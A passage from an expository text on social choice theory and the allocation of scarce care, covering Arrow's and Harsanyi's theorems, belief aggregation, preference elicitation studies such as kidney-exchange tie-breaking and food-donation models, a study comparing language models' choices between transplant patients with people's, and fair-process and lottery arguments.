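Majority voting fails the consistency condition when there is a cycle. The independence condition is easier to break by accident. With weights of 0.45 on total years, 0.25 on the worst-off and 0.3 on waiting order, the home-care formula put B above A, by 0.725 to 0.679. The formula divides each waiting-order figure by the best one, so if somebody withdraws plan C, A's 50% becomes the best and every value in that column changes. A then beats B by 0.8125 to 0.805, although neither plan has changed. A formula with fixed scales, like the lung score's, avoids this fault.

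The proof of Arrow's theorem uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the collective ranking does too, whatever anyone else thinks. The Pareto principle makes the whole board decisive. Suppose that Ada and Ben are also decisive as a pair, and that the members have the rankings in the original table. Ada and Ben both prefer B to C, so the board must rank B above C and then decide where to place A.

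If the board ranks A at least as high as B, consistency requires it to rank A above C, which agrees with Ada alone. If it ranks B above A instead, it agrees with Ben alone. Either way, one member has prevailed against the other two on one pair of plans. By independence, that member will prevail on that pair whenever the three divide over it in the same way.

A member who prevails over the others on one pair must also prevail on every other pair. Suppose Ada prevails on A against C. Consider a new set of rankings in which Ada puts A first, C second and B last, while Ben and Cleo both put C first. The board ranks A above C because Ada prevails on that pair, and C above B because everyone does, so it must rank A above B. Ben and Cleo could have ranked A and B either way, so by independence the board ranks A above B whenever Ada does. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs and make her a dictator.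 On a larger board, the same argument shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating it leaves a single decisive person.

Arrow's theorem rules out a general method that works well on every set of rankings. A rule can still work well on the rankings a particular board has, as majority voting does after the correction to plan B. How a board should collect honest rankings is a separate problem that the theorem doesn't cover.

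### What rankings leave out

The rules in Arrow's framework use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Suppose two applicants want the same home-care place, which would spare one of them years of pain and the other a short bus journey. Both rank getting the place above not getting it, so their rankings don't show that one would gain far more. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)*, Amartya Sen traced Arrow's impossibility result to this lack of information.

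In 1970 Sen extended the framework to include information about people's welfare. An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or that one person's gain is at least as large as another's loss. Comparing how well off people are makes leximin possible, a rule that favours the option whose worst-off person does best and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off, and so on. Comparing gains and losses makes the utilitarian sum possible, which picks the option with the largest total welfare.

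The rules can disagree even when both kinds of comparison are available. Suppose a care service must choose between schedules X and Y for two patients, Rosa and Tom. On a common welfare scale, Rosa would be at 1 under X and 4 under Y, while Tom would be at 9 under X and 5 under Y.

| Figures for (Rosa, Tom) | Schedule X | Schedule Y | Choice by sum | Choice by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | (1, 9) | (4, 5) | X | Y |
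| With 10 added to both of Rosa's figures | (11, 9) | (14, 5) | X | X |
| With the square root of every figure | (1, 3) | (2, 2.24) | Y | Y |

Adding 10 to both of Rosa's figures leaves every gain and loss the same, so the same option still has the largest sum. But it can change who is worse off, and therefore leximin's choice, so a service that can compare only gains has no basis for using leximin. Taking the square root of all four figures keeps them in the same order, so leximin's choice stays the same. It does change the size of the gains, which can change which option has the largest sum. A service that can compare only levels therefore has no basis for adding the figures.

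Chapman gives a short proof of how strongly comparing gains favours the sum. The proof assumes that the ranking is consistent, obeys the Pareto principle, stays the same when people's names are swapped, and depends only on the sizes of gains and losses. Take the options (1, 3, 3) and (4, 1, 1), with totals of 7 and 6, and suppose that the first is not better.

1. Swapping names turns (4, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 4), so (1, 3, 3) is not better than (1, 1, 4) either.
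2. Subtracting 2 from the last person's figure in both options changes nobody's gain or loss, so (1, 3, 1) is not better than (1, 1, 2).
3. Swapping names turns (1, 3, 1) into (1, 1, 3), so (1, 1, 3) is not better than (1, 1, 2).

But (1, 1, 3) is better for the last person and the same for the others, so it is better by the Pareto principle. The supposition must therefore be false, and the option with the larger total is better. The same steps work for any two options with different totals.

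Anyone who dislikes the sum has to reject one of the assumptions. Chapman once rejected consistency but now objects to comparing gains between people or values. He points out that the person listed first has 3 units at stake in the original choice and none after step 1, so the proof treats a loss as transferable between people. A utilitarian would reply that this is what impartiality means.

More information about welfare doesn't remove every limit. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and gains in welfare can be compared between people, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

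### Are comparisons between people facts?

Arrow's framework lacks interpersonal comparisons, which research could supply if they are factual. In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins influenced many of his colleagues by separating such comparisons from scientific economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* adds that he later said he had meant only to clarify that the comparisons were normative, and that he thought them useful and necessary.

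Economists who wanted to avoid value judgements were left with the Pareto principle, under which they could recommend a change only if nobody lost by it. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) describes how little this allowed them to say about real policies. In the 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the principle by asking whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers, even if they never did. This test measures everyone's gains and losses in money. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice policy which notes that, by this test, a city should move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one, because richer residents can pay more for protection. The test therefore contains a hidden judgement about whose gains count.

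Some comparisons between people are matters of fact rather than value judgements. Someone in constant pain is worse off in that respect than someone with a mild cold, and a board member who denied it would be mistaken. Other comparisons may be factual but impossible to check. If Rosa and Tom both rate their happiness at 7 out of 10, nobody can be sure they use the scale the same way.

Deciding what to compare is the normative part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the figures in a welfare comparison could stand for happiness, resources, opportunities or something else. The home-care table uses healthy years and counts a year as equally valuable for everyone. Once that is decided, the staff can estimate who gains more. A board member who thinks a year matters more to someone with young children can accept the staff's estimates and still reject the comparison.

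We can also escape Arrow's theorem by giving up independence while still using only people's rankings. For example, before moving goods from Jones to Smith, a planner could ask whether both prefer Jones's goods to Smith's. If they do, that is a reason for the transfer, and it doesn't require measuring how happy either person is. Arrow's independence condition rules out this question because it involves an imaginary option in which the two swap goods.

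### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi found a different route to a sum in 1955, using choices under risk. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. It follows that society's utility for any outcome *x* is

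$$W(x) = a_1 u_1(x) + a_2 u_2(x) + \dots + a_n u_n(x) + b$$

where $u_i$ is person *i*'s utility, $a_i$ is a weight and *b* is a constant.

The reason is that society's utility can depend only on the individual utilities, since society is indifferent whenever everyone else is. Call this dependence *F*, and write $u(x)$ for the list of everyone's utilities at *x*. A lottery that gives *x* with probability *p* and *y* otherwise averages each person's utilities, and it averages society's in the same way, so that

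$$F\big(p\,u(x) + (1-p)\,u(y)\big) = p\,F(u(x)) + (1-p)\,F(u(y))$$

A function that preserves averages like this has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it wouldn't settle the home-care board's disagreement over them. It guarantees that the weights are positive only under a stronger version of the Pareto principle. A person's choices between lotteries are also the same whether her utilities run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, so somebody has to decide how her scale compares with everyone else's before a weight means anything.

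Harsanyi thought he had given an argument for utilitarianism. Sen objected that utilities of this kind represent people's choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off they are. Suppose Rosa and Tom are both cautious and rank lotteries by the average square root of their welfare. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights then adds the square roots and picks schedule Y, as in the last row of the table, whereas a utilitarian maximising total welfare would pick X. Harsanyi's defenders have to show that the utilities in his theorem measure welfare. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin defended the theorem's utilitarian significance in 2016, according to the obituary *Philippe Mongin*.

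In Harsanyi's other argument, an impartial observer chooses as if she had an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. Each board member could imagine being a randomly chosen applicant, for instance. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a very cautious observer would come close to caring only about the worst-off, so two members with the same forecasts could still choose differently if one is more cautious.

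Peter Diamond raised another objection, about fairness, in 1967. Suppose Rosa and Tom have equal claims to one place. With equal weights, giving it to Rosa, giving it to Tom and tossing a coin all have the same expected total utility, so Harsanyi's rule ranks them equally. Most people would think the coin toss fairer. A supporter of the rule could count the unfairness of skipping the toss as part of the outcome, but then the utilities would have to measure more than who got the care.

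### Agreement that depends on disagreement

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on probabilities. If they don't, even a unanimous vote can mislead.

Suppose a city proposes to give a shared nursing team to whichever of two districts, North and South, turns out to have more frail residents. The chosen district would gain 10 healthy years and the other would lose 10. North's representative is 90% sure that North has more frail residents, and South's is 90% sure that South does. Each expects a gain of

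$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$$

and both vote for the move. If they instead shared a belief that North has more with probability *p*, North would expect $20p - 10$ and South would expect $10 - 20p$. These always add up to zero. Whenever one representative expects to gain, the other expects to lose the same amount, and at $p = 0.5$ neither has a reason to support the move. Any shared belief therefore ends the unanimity. A census would turn a 2–0 vote into an open conflict.

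Mongin (2015) named this kind of agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. He argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to support the shared choice, because people make that choice for opposite reasons. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that trade will end the country's traditional way of life, while others want a little more convenience and think the traditions are safe, so at least one group will be disappointed.

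Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel between two men. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six. Both men are that confident, although they can't both be right. Because both prefer the duel, the Pareto principle would make society prefer it too.

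Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditions and make life easier for the poor. "Cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, "sentimentalists" feel the reverse, and both groups still want the bridge. He thinks this agreement doesn't count either, because the observer would have to decide which group valued the effects correctly.

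That seems less convincing. In this version, nobody will discover that the bridge does something unexpected, so no fact would end the agreement. And Mongin's definition covers any preference that people share for different reasons. After the correction to plan B, Ada prefers it to plan A because it gives more total years, and Ben because it gives more years to the worst-off. Neither minds the other's reason, and someone who cared only about those two criteria would also prefer B.

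### Combining forecasts and values together

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that it doesn't work in general to combine people's forecasts, combine their values separately, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values, that the group adopts any belief everyone shares, and that it never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers. The only rules that meet these conditions adopt one person's beliefs as the group's.

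In the nursing team example, suppose the move also takes 1 healthy year from each district. Each representative still expects their own district to gain 7 years. But whichever district gets the team will gain 9 and the other will lose 11, so a planner who counts the districts equally expects an overall loss of 2 years, whatever probability she uses. To agree with the unanimous vote, she has to favour one district's interests and its representative's forecast.

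If she adopts North's forecast outright, she must give North's interests more than 56% of the weight. If the loss is 7 years each, the representatives still expect a net gain of 1 year apiece, but she must give North about 94%. The required weight approaches 100% as the loss approaches 8 years. A rule that follows every unanimous vote of this kind therefore leaves almost no room for compromise.

Mongin proved a related result in 1995. He assumed that the members of a group and an observer all maximise expected utility, and that the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough. If the observer follows the weak Pareto principle, she must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If she follows the strong version, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, she cannot have consistent preferences.

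Gilboa and colleagues respond by limiting the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. With that limit, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for any event is a weighted average of individual probabilities. The planner can now reject the nursing team's move despite the representatives' unanimous vote, because they disagree about the probabilities. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not determine either set of weights.

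Averaging probabilities also has a weakness, which Mongin illustrates with an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the total number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball puts this at 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even, but averaging their estimates still gives 10%.

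If the two people shared their estimates, both would work this out and change their answer to 100%, as in Aumann's theorem. A home-care board should therefore ask its forecasters to explain their figures to each other before it averages them.

Simple averaging has another fault: the result can depend on whether a group averages its estimates before or after its members learn the same thing. Suppose two members put the chance that plan B will work at 20% and 80%, and a trial gives a result four times as likely if B works as if it doesn't. Averaging first gives 50%, which the trial raises to 80%. If the members update first, they reach 50% and 94%, which average 72%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, under a mild Pareto condition and a continuity condition, a group can avoid such conflicts only by adding individual values and combining beliefs geometrically. Taking the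 geometric mean of the two members' odds gives 80% in either order. This wouldn't help with the urn, because the geometric average of 10% and 10% is still 10%.

Another approach, from economists of the ex post school, keeps people's values but replaces their probabilities with the observer's own forecast, and applies the Pareto principle to outcomes. For the nursing team, that forecast could be the census. Mongin objects that the school doesn't say how to choose the forecast. This is a fair criticism of a general theory, but it matters less for a board with a well-tested model.

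Some forecasters give a range of probabilities rather than one figure. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that, for groups of such people, a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting individual tastes even when everyone has the same range. Agreement on the evidence therefore doesn't remove every impossibility result.

### Adding gains or multiplying them

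In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. Chapman compares both rules with a third, using three options. The third rule minimises the largest complaint, meaning the most that anyone loses by not getting their best option.

| Option | Xavier | Yvonne | Zak | Sum | Product | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
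| N | 6 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 120 | 7 |
| O | 1 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 90 | 7 |
| P | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 96 | 6 |

The sum chooses O, the product chooses N, and the complaints rule chooses P. If all of Xavier's figures are doubled, the sum switches to N, but the product still chooses N because every product doubles. We can therefore apply the product rule without knowing how a unit of Xavier's gain compares with a unit of Zak's. Chapman thinks this makes the rule suitable for combining values that have no common measure.

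In the original home-care table, multiplying the three columns gives 15,000 for A, 30,000 for B and 40,500 for C, so C wins. C would still win if the staff recorded years in days. But the result depends on where each scale starts. If the worst plan in each column scores zero, all three products are zero, because each plan is worst at something. If the staff count only total years above 44, the products become 4,000 for A, 3,600 for B and 900 for C, and A wins. In bargaining, the natural starting point is what people would get without an agreement. A public programme has no obvious starting point, so the board would have to choose one, and that choice could determine the winner.

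In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule people find more intuitive. They asked participants in the United States to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals. Each proposal helped three equal groups by different amounts, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit or lengthening life. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

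Suppose one proposal would save each of three groups \$51 a visit, and another would save one group \$1 and the other two \$101 each. The second has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the first has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Ranking proposals by product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of logarithms, so a given percentage gain counts equally at any level. On this measure, raising one group from \$1 to \$51 counts nearly six times as much as raising another from \$51 to \$101.

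When the rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, they chose the product rule's proposal in 116 of 216 answers, the sum rule's in 37 and the remaining proposal in 63. Participants who saw a chart favoured the product rule's proposal even more strongly, by 165 answers to 26, although the sum rule's proposal covered the largest area in the chart.

These results are good evidence against assuming that the sum matches most people's intuitions, but weaker evidence for the product in particular. When both rules recommended the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, against the 44 expected from guessing, so many of them may have found the numbers hard to follow. Moore and colleagues found that the product matched people's choices better than a sum with a penalty for inequality or a rule that considers only the worst-off group. But asking for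 a compromise may encourage people to look for something every group could accept. They might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

The survey also can't determine which rule a board ought to use. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, call a person's views about how society should combine people's tastes "aggregation-values". Ada might favour the sum and Ben leximin for moral reasons, even when they see the same figures, and the board would need another rule to choose between those two by vote.

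### Research on AI systems

Designers of AI systems meet the same problem when they train one model on the judgements of people who disagree. The usual method of learning a score from people's choices, described in the previous section, can't represent a cycle. If it learned from the original votes of Ada, Ben and Cleo, it would give plans A, B and C equal utilities, because each plan wins half of its comparisons. The model would then predict an even split on every pair, although the board divides two to one on each.

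Moore and colleagues mention an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that explicit aggregation rules may align AI systems better than asking a language model to find the agreement. Much of the recent research instead aims to have models represent people's differing preferences. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on this and distinguish three goals: covering the range of views that people hold, following a particular view when asked, and reproducing how common each view is in a population.

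None of these goals requires the model to combine conflicting rankings into one, so neither Arrow's nor Harsanyi's theorem limits whether a system can meet them. The system still has to represent people accurately, and matching the population as a whole can hide large errors about groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group but still gives the correct population share of 50%.

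The survey acknowledges that combining preferences can be useful when a system must eventually choose an action, as an allocation system always must.

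## Choosing an objective without agreement

An allocation system has to use some objective even while people disagree about which one it should be. The home-care board could survey the city's residents and use their weights, or it could adopt a procedure such as a vote or a lottery. A survey seems to turn a dispute about values into a question of fact, because researchers can measure what people value.

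A good survey can show how people rank different applicants, how much they disagree and whether they answer the same way twice. But like OPTN's survey for the lung score, it can't show that the system should use the resulting weights. It is reasonable for a public service to follow what most residents prefer, but choosing to do so is still a value judgement.

### From choices to weights

People struggle to state weights reliably. The health researcher Erik Nord asked people how many outcomes of one kind they would give up for a given number of another kind. The philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, reports that their answers rose when the question started from a higher number.

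Many researchers instead show people two cases at a time and ask which should get the good. They then fit a model to the choices, often the Bradley–Terry model, which is the random-error model from the discussion of plural values. If each case has a score $p = e^u$, the chance that someone picks case *i* over case *j* is $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Suppose 63 of 100 people pick patient *a* over *b*, 72 pick *a* over *c*, and 58 pick *b* over *c*. The best-fitting scores for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59.

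The scores measure how predictable people's choices are, not how much stronger they think one claim is than another. If 99 of 100 people put *a* just ahead of *b*, then *a*'s score is 99 times *b*'s. If 60 of 100 think *a* has a far stronger claim and the other 40 favour *b*, then *a*'s score is 1.5 times *b*'s.

The last step is to combine people's views. Researchers can fit one set of scores to everybody's choices, but this hides some disagreements. If half the respondents always favour the younger patient and half always favour the older, the two patients get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about age. Researchers can instead fit a separate model to each person and combine the models with a voting rule, which keeps a record of who disagreed.

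### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the pooled method. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap those donors with one another. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age ranked first, with 80 for and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). They left out the fourth-ranked factor, having dependants (18 to 5).

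Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Participants picked the healthy young light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the patient with the opposite traits in 6.4%.

The top patient's score was 1 and the next one's was 0.236. Freedman and colleagues warned that this difference doesn't make saving the first patient more than four times as important as saving the second. They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their software found the largest possible number of transplants, then compared the sets of transplants that reached that number and chose the one with the highest total score.

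In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary software and the new version each found a match for about 62% of pairs. The ordinary software treated all eight types of patient about equally, whereas the new version matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The difference mainly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with numbers between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, the results hardly changed. People who agreed on the order therefore didn't need to agree on the numbers, but only because the scores were used just to break ties. In a weighted sum like the lung score, the sizes of the numbers matter too.

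Some of the participants' apparent values may have been predictions. Someone who passed over the patient with skin cancer might have overestimated how likely the cancer was to return, and Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should hear from experts on such medical questions. The researchers also filtered people's preferences before counting them. They left race out of the profiles because most participants thought it an unacceptable ground for priority, and they note that software trained on profiles with race might have learned to use it. Hardly anyone would object to leaving it out, but excluding some preferences requires a premise beyond "follow people's preferences". The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using the weights in a real exchange.

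### Individual models for food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a separate model for each participant. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to local organisations. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the food may not reach the people who need it most.

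The study ran for a year with 23 participants drawn from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, of whom 15 completed every individual session. Each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, the time since their last donation and other factors. From these answers, software learned a list of weights $\beta_i$ for person *i*, so that a recipient with features *x* had the value

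$$u_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$$

Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule gives a recipient one point for each alternative that a model ranks below it and adds the points across models. The system then recommends the recipient with the highest total to the staff. If the home-care board used this rule on Ada, Ben and Cleo's rankings, plans A, B and C would get three points each, turning the cycle into a three-way tie. The Borda rule is compatible with Arrow's theorem because it doesn't satisfy independence, so adding another food bank to the list can change the order of two others.

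Participants said that the models represented their beliefs and that they trusted the combined algorithm. On past data, the algorithm spread donations more equitably than the staff had, without reducing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions.

This is encouraging evidence that people accept a rule more readily if they helped write it, but it comes from a small group of volunteers who already supported the charity. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

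### Asking people about the objective itself

In both studies, people judged cases and the researchers decided how to combine the judgements. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), propose asking people what the system should aim at as well. Their main example is dislike of inequality. Person *i* values an allocation *x* at

$$v_i(x) = u_i(x) - \alpha_i I_i^{+}(x) - \beta_i I_i^{-}(x)$$

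where $u_i$ is the benefit she receives, $I_i^+$ is how far she falls behind others on average, and $I_i^-$ is how far she is ahead. The numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ say how much she minds each. The designer then maximises the sum of $v_i$ instead of the sum of $u_i$.

Suppose a service has 100 hours of care to divide between Rosa and Tom. Tom gains 1.2 units of benefit from each hour he receives, and Rosa gains 1. Maximising total benefit gives Tom every hour, for a total of 120 units. If both have $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new objective gives Tom about 45 hours and Rosa about 55, so that each gets about 54.5 units. The total falls by 9%, to 109, but the allocation reflects what both of them say they want.

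Shirali and colleagues prove that the proportional loss in total benefit grows at most linearly with people's dislike of inequality, and that this limit doesn't depend on the number of people. An individual can still lose heavily, as Tom does here, and the worst individual loss can grow as the number of people increases.

The proposal gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Tom doesn't mind inequality and Rosa's true $\alpha$ is 0.05. The system would give Tom everything if Rosa answered honestly, but would divide the benefit equally if she claimed an $\alpha$ of 0.1. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers. A deeper limit is that the designer still chooses which objectives people may express and still adds up their values. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first whatever others want can report a dislike of inequality, but the system will trade it off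 against everyone else's preferences.

### Views that single comparisons miss

Some people care about the pattern a rule produces over many cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that choices between two options in one case can fail to reveal such values, however many choices researchers collect.

Suppose a programme has two places to fill, and for each it must choose between an applicant from North district and one from South. Both times, the northern applicant would gain slightly more healthy years. A board member cares about healthy years, but she cares four times as much about each district getting a place. The table shows how the four possible rules score on each aim, from 0 to 1.

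| First place | Second place | One place each | Healthy years | Her overall value (weights 0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks her who should get the first place and doesn't mention the second. Her concern for the districts favours the southern applicant if the second place is going to the north, and the northern applicant if it is going to the south. These possibilities cancel out, so only healthy years affect her answer, and she leans towards the north. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second place. A system that learned from her answers would give both places to the north, a rule she values at 0.2, when she could have had one she values at 0.9.

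Flanigan and Si state this generally. Let $u_j(F)$ be how well rule *F* serves aim *j*, and let $F_{x \to y}$ be the same rule with its decision in case *x* changed to *y*. The aim's support for *y* over *y′* is

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'})$$

If this number is the same for every *F*, comparisons can capture the aim. If it is $+\delta$ for half the possible rules and $-\delta$ for the other half, they call the aim perfectly inseparable. They prove that someone with such an aim answers as she would without it, except that the noise in her answers may change, so more data can't recover the aim.

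The theorem assumes that people weigh all the possible background rules evenly. A respondent who suspects that the current system neglects the south might favour the southern applicant every time, and the researcher could then conclude that she prefers southerners when she wants balance. Aims that are only partly inseparable also distort the results rather than vanishing from them. Aims that can be inseparable include proportional shares for different groups, priority for whoever does worst in the long run and equal treatment of similar people.

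One partial remedy is to include the background in the question. Lee and colleagues included some of it by telling participants how long each organisation had gone without a donation. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

They also recommend letting people decline to choose, and they distinguish two reasons someone might. She may be indifferent, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or torn, as when it will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. In their simulations, letting people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their values.

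### Language models and the coin flip

If surveys are slow, a designer might ask a language model to choose as people would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, choices that people had faced in earlier studies. All nine predate today's leading models, which may behave differently.

In the first test, two patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. The models mostly shared the majority's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. People made the less popular choice in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs, depending on the model.

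In the second set of cases, the models compared the eight patients from the kidney exchange study. All of them agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two, but many put drinking ahead of age, while people had put age first. The two DeepSeek models picked the younger patient whatever the other facts, which people didn't do. In a third set of cases, chosen because people disagree about them, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time.

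The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in every kind of case, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Further training on human choices helped only partly. The researchers had 132 people make 40 choices each, then trained smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, which was about as accurate as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When a coin flip was available, the trained models failed to predict more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person chose to flip.

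These results are a good reason not to substitute such a model for a survey. They don't show that the models' weights were wrong, since someone who thinks years gained should matter more than waiting time would prefer the models' weights. The models' consistency isn't clearly a fault either. A transplant system that picked the less popular patient 17% of the time would reproduce the spread of public opinion, but it would treat identical patients differently.

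It is also unclear why people choose a coin flip. In ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), a news report on the study, Hosseini suggests that they may do so to avoid responsibility. They may instead think the two patients have equal claims, and only that is a reason for a real system to use a lottery.

### Voting on the objective

A board that knows what everyone values still has to choose the weights, and its members could vote on them before they know who has applied. Suppose three members want total years to have a weight of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 respectively, with the rest split equally between the other two criteria, and each prefers weights closer to their own. A weight of 0.55 would win a majority vote against any other, because the members who want 0.45 and 0.55 would vote against anything higher, and those who want 0.55 and 0.65 would vote against anything lower. With that weight,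 the home-care formula selects plan B.

This works because the members disagree on only one dimension. If they also disagreed about how to split the remainder, their votes could form a cycle.

The member who wanted 0.65 has a reason to accept 0.55 because her view counted as much as anyone else's, and a different rule would have had to give somebody's view extra weight. That reason is weaker for someone in a permanent minority, or if the majority voted from self-interest or prejudice, which counting votes equally does not prevent.

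Daniels contrasts voting on a moral question with a group choosing one flavour of ice cream to buy, where the people who wanted vanilla lose only a pleasure. Someone who loses a moral vote may have to go along with what she believes is wrong, and hearing that most people disagree gives her no reason to think otherwise.

### Fair process

Daniels wanted rationing decisions to go through a process that answers this complaint. He was writing in the late 1990s about cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks treatments by health gained per dollar. In 1990, a formula of this kind led Oregon's Health Services Commission to rank capping teeth above removing an appendix. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, many times the price of a cap, so the same money produced a larger total benefit when spent on caps.

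Some economists hoped to repair such formulas by adding moral weights, for instance to favour the sickest. Daniels objected that people disagreed about the weights themselves. When he put hypothetical cases to students and health professionals, a few wanted to maximise total benefit and a few wanted to put the worst-off first, however much total benefit was lost. Most would give up some benefit to help the worst-off, but they differed widely over how much. He concluded that a formula should inform the people who deliberate rather than replace them.

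He proposed four conditions, initially for American health insurers deciding which new treatments to cover:

- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons are of a kind that all parties agree bear on meeting people's needs with limited resources.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

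The process may still end in a vote. But the losers can see that the majority acted on considerations they also regard as relevant, even if they would have weighed them differently. Cleo, who wants places given out in waiting order, can accept that healthy years for the worst-off are a proper concern. She would have no such reason to accept a plan the others chose because it favoured their relatives.

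Software makes some of this easier, because people can publish an objective with its exact weights and anyone can check whether the system followed them. But nobody deliberates when a lung becomes available at night, so people have to deliberate when they set the weights and again when they review the results. An appeal must therefore be able to change the objective, as well as correct errors in one patient's data.

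### Lotteries

Daniels also describes two patients, Alice and Betty, who will both die within a week without a heart transplant. They are the same age and have waited equally long. With the one available heart, Alice would live two years and Betty 20. Maximising years of life would mean giving the heart to Betty, but Alice can ask why she should give up her only chance because someone else would gain more.

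An equal lottery answers her, but it reduces the expected gain from 20 years to 11. The philosopher Dan Brock proposed chances in proportion to the benefits, which would give Alice roughly a 10% chance. The expected gain is then 18.2 years. If Alice loses, she can still say that the procedure took her claim into account, which she could not say if the heart had gone straight to Betty.

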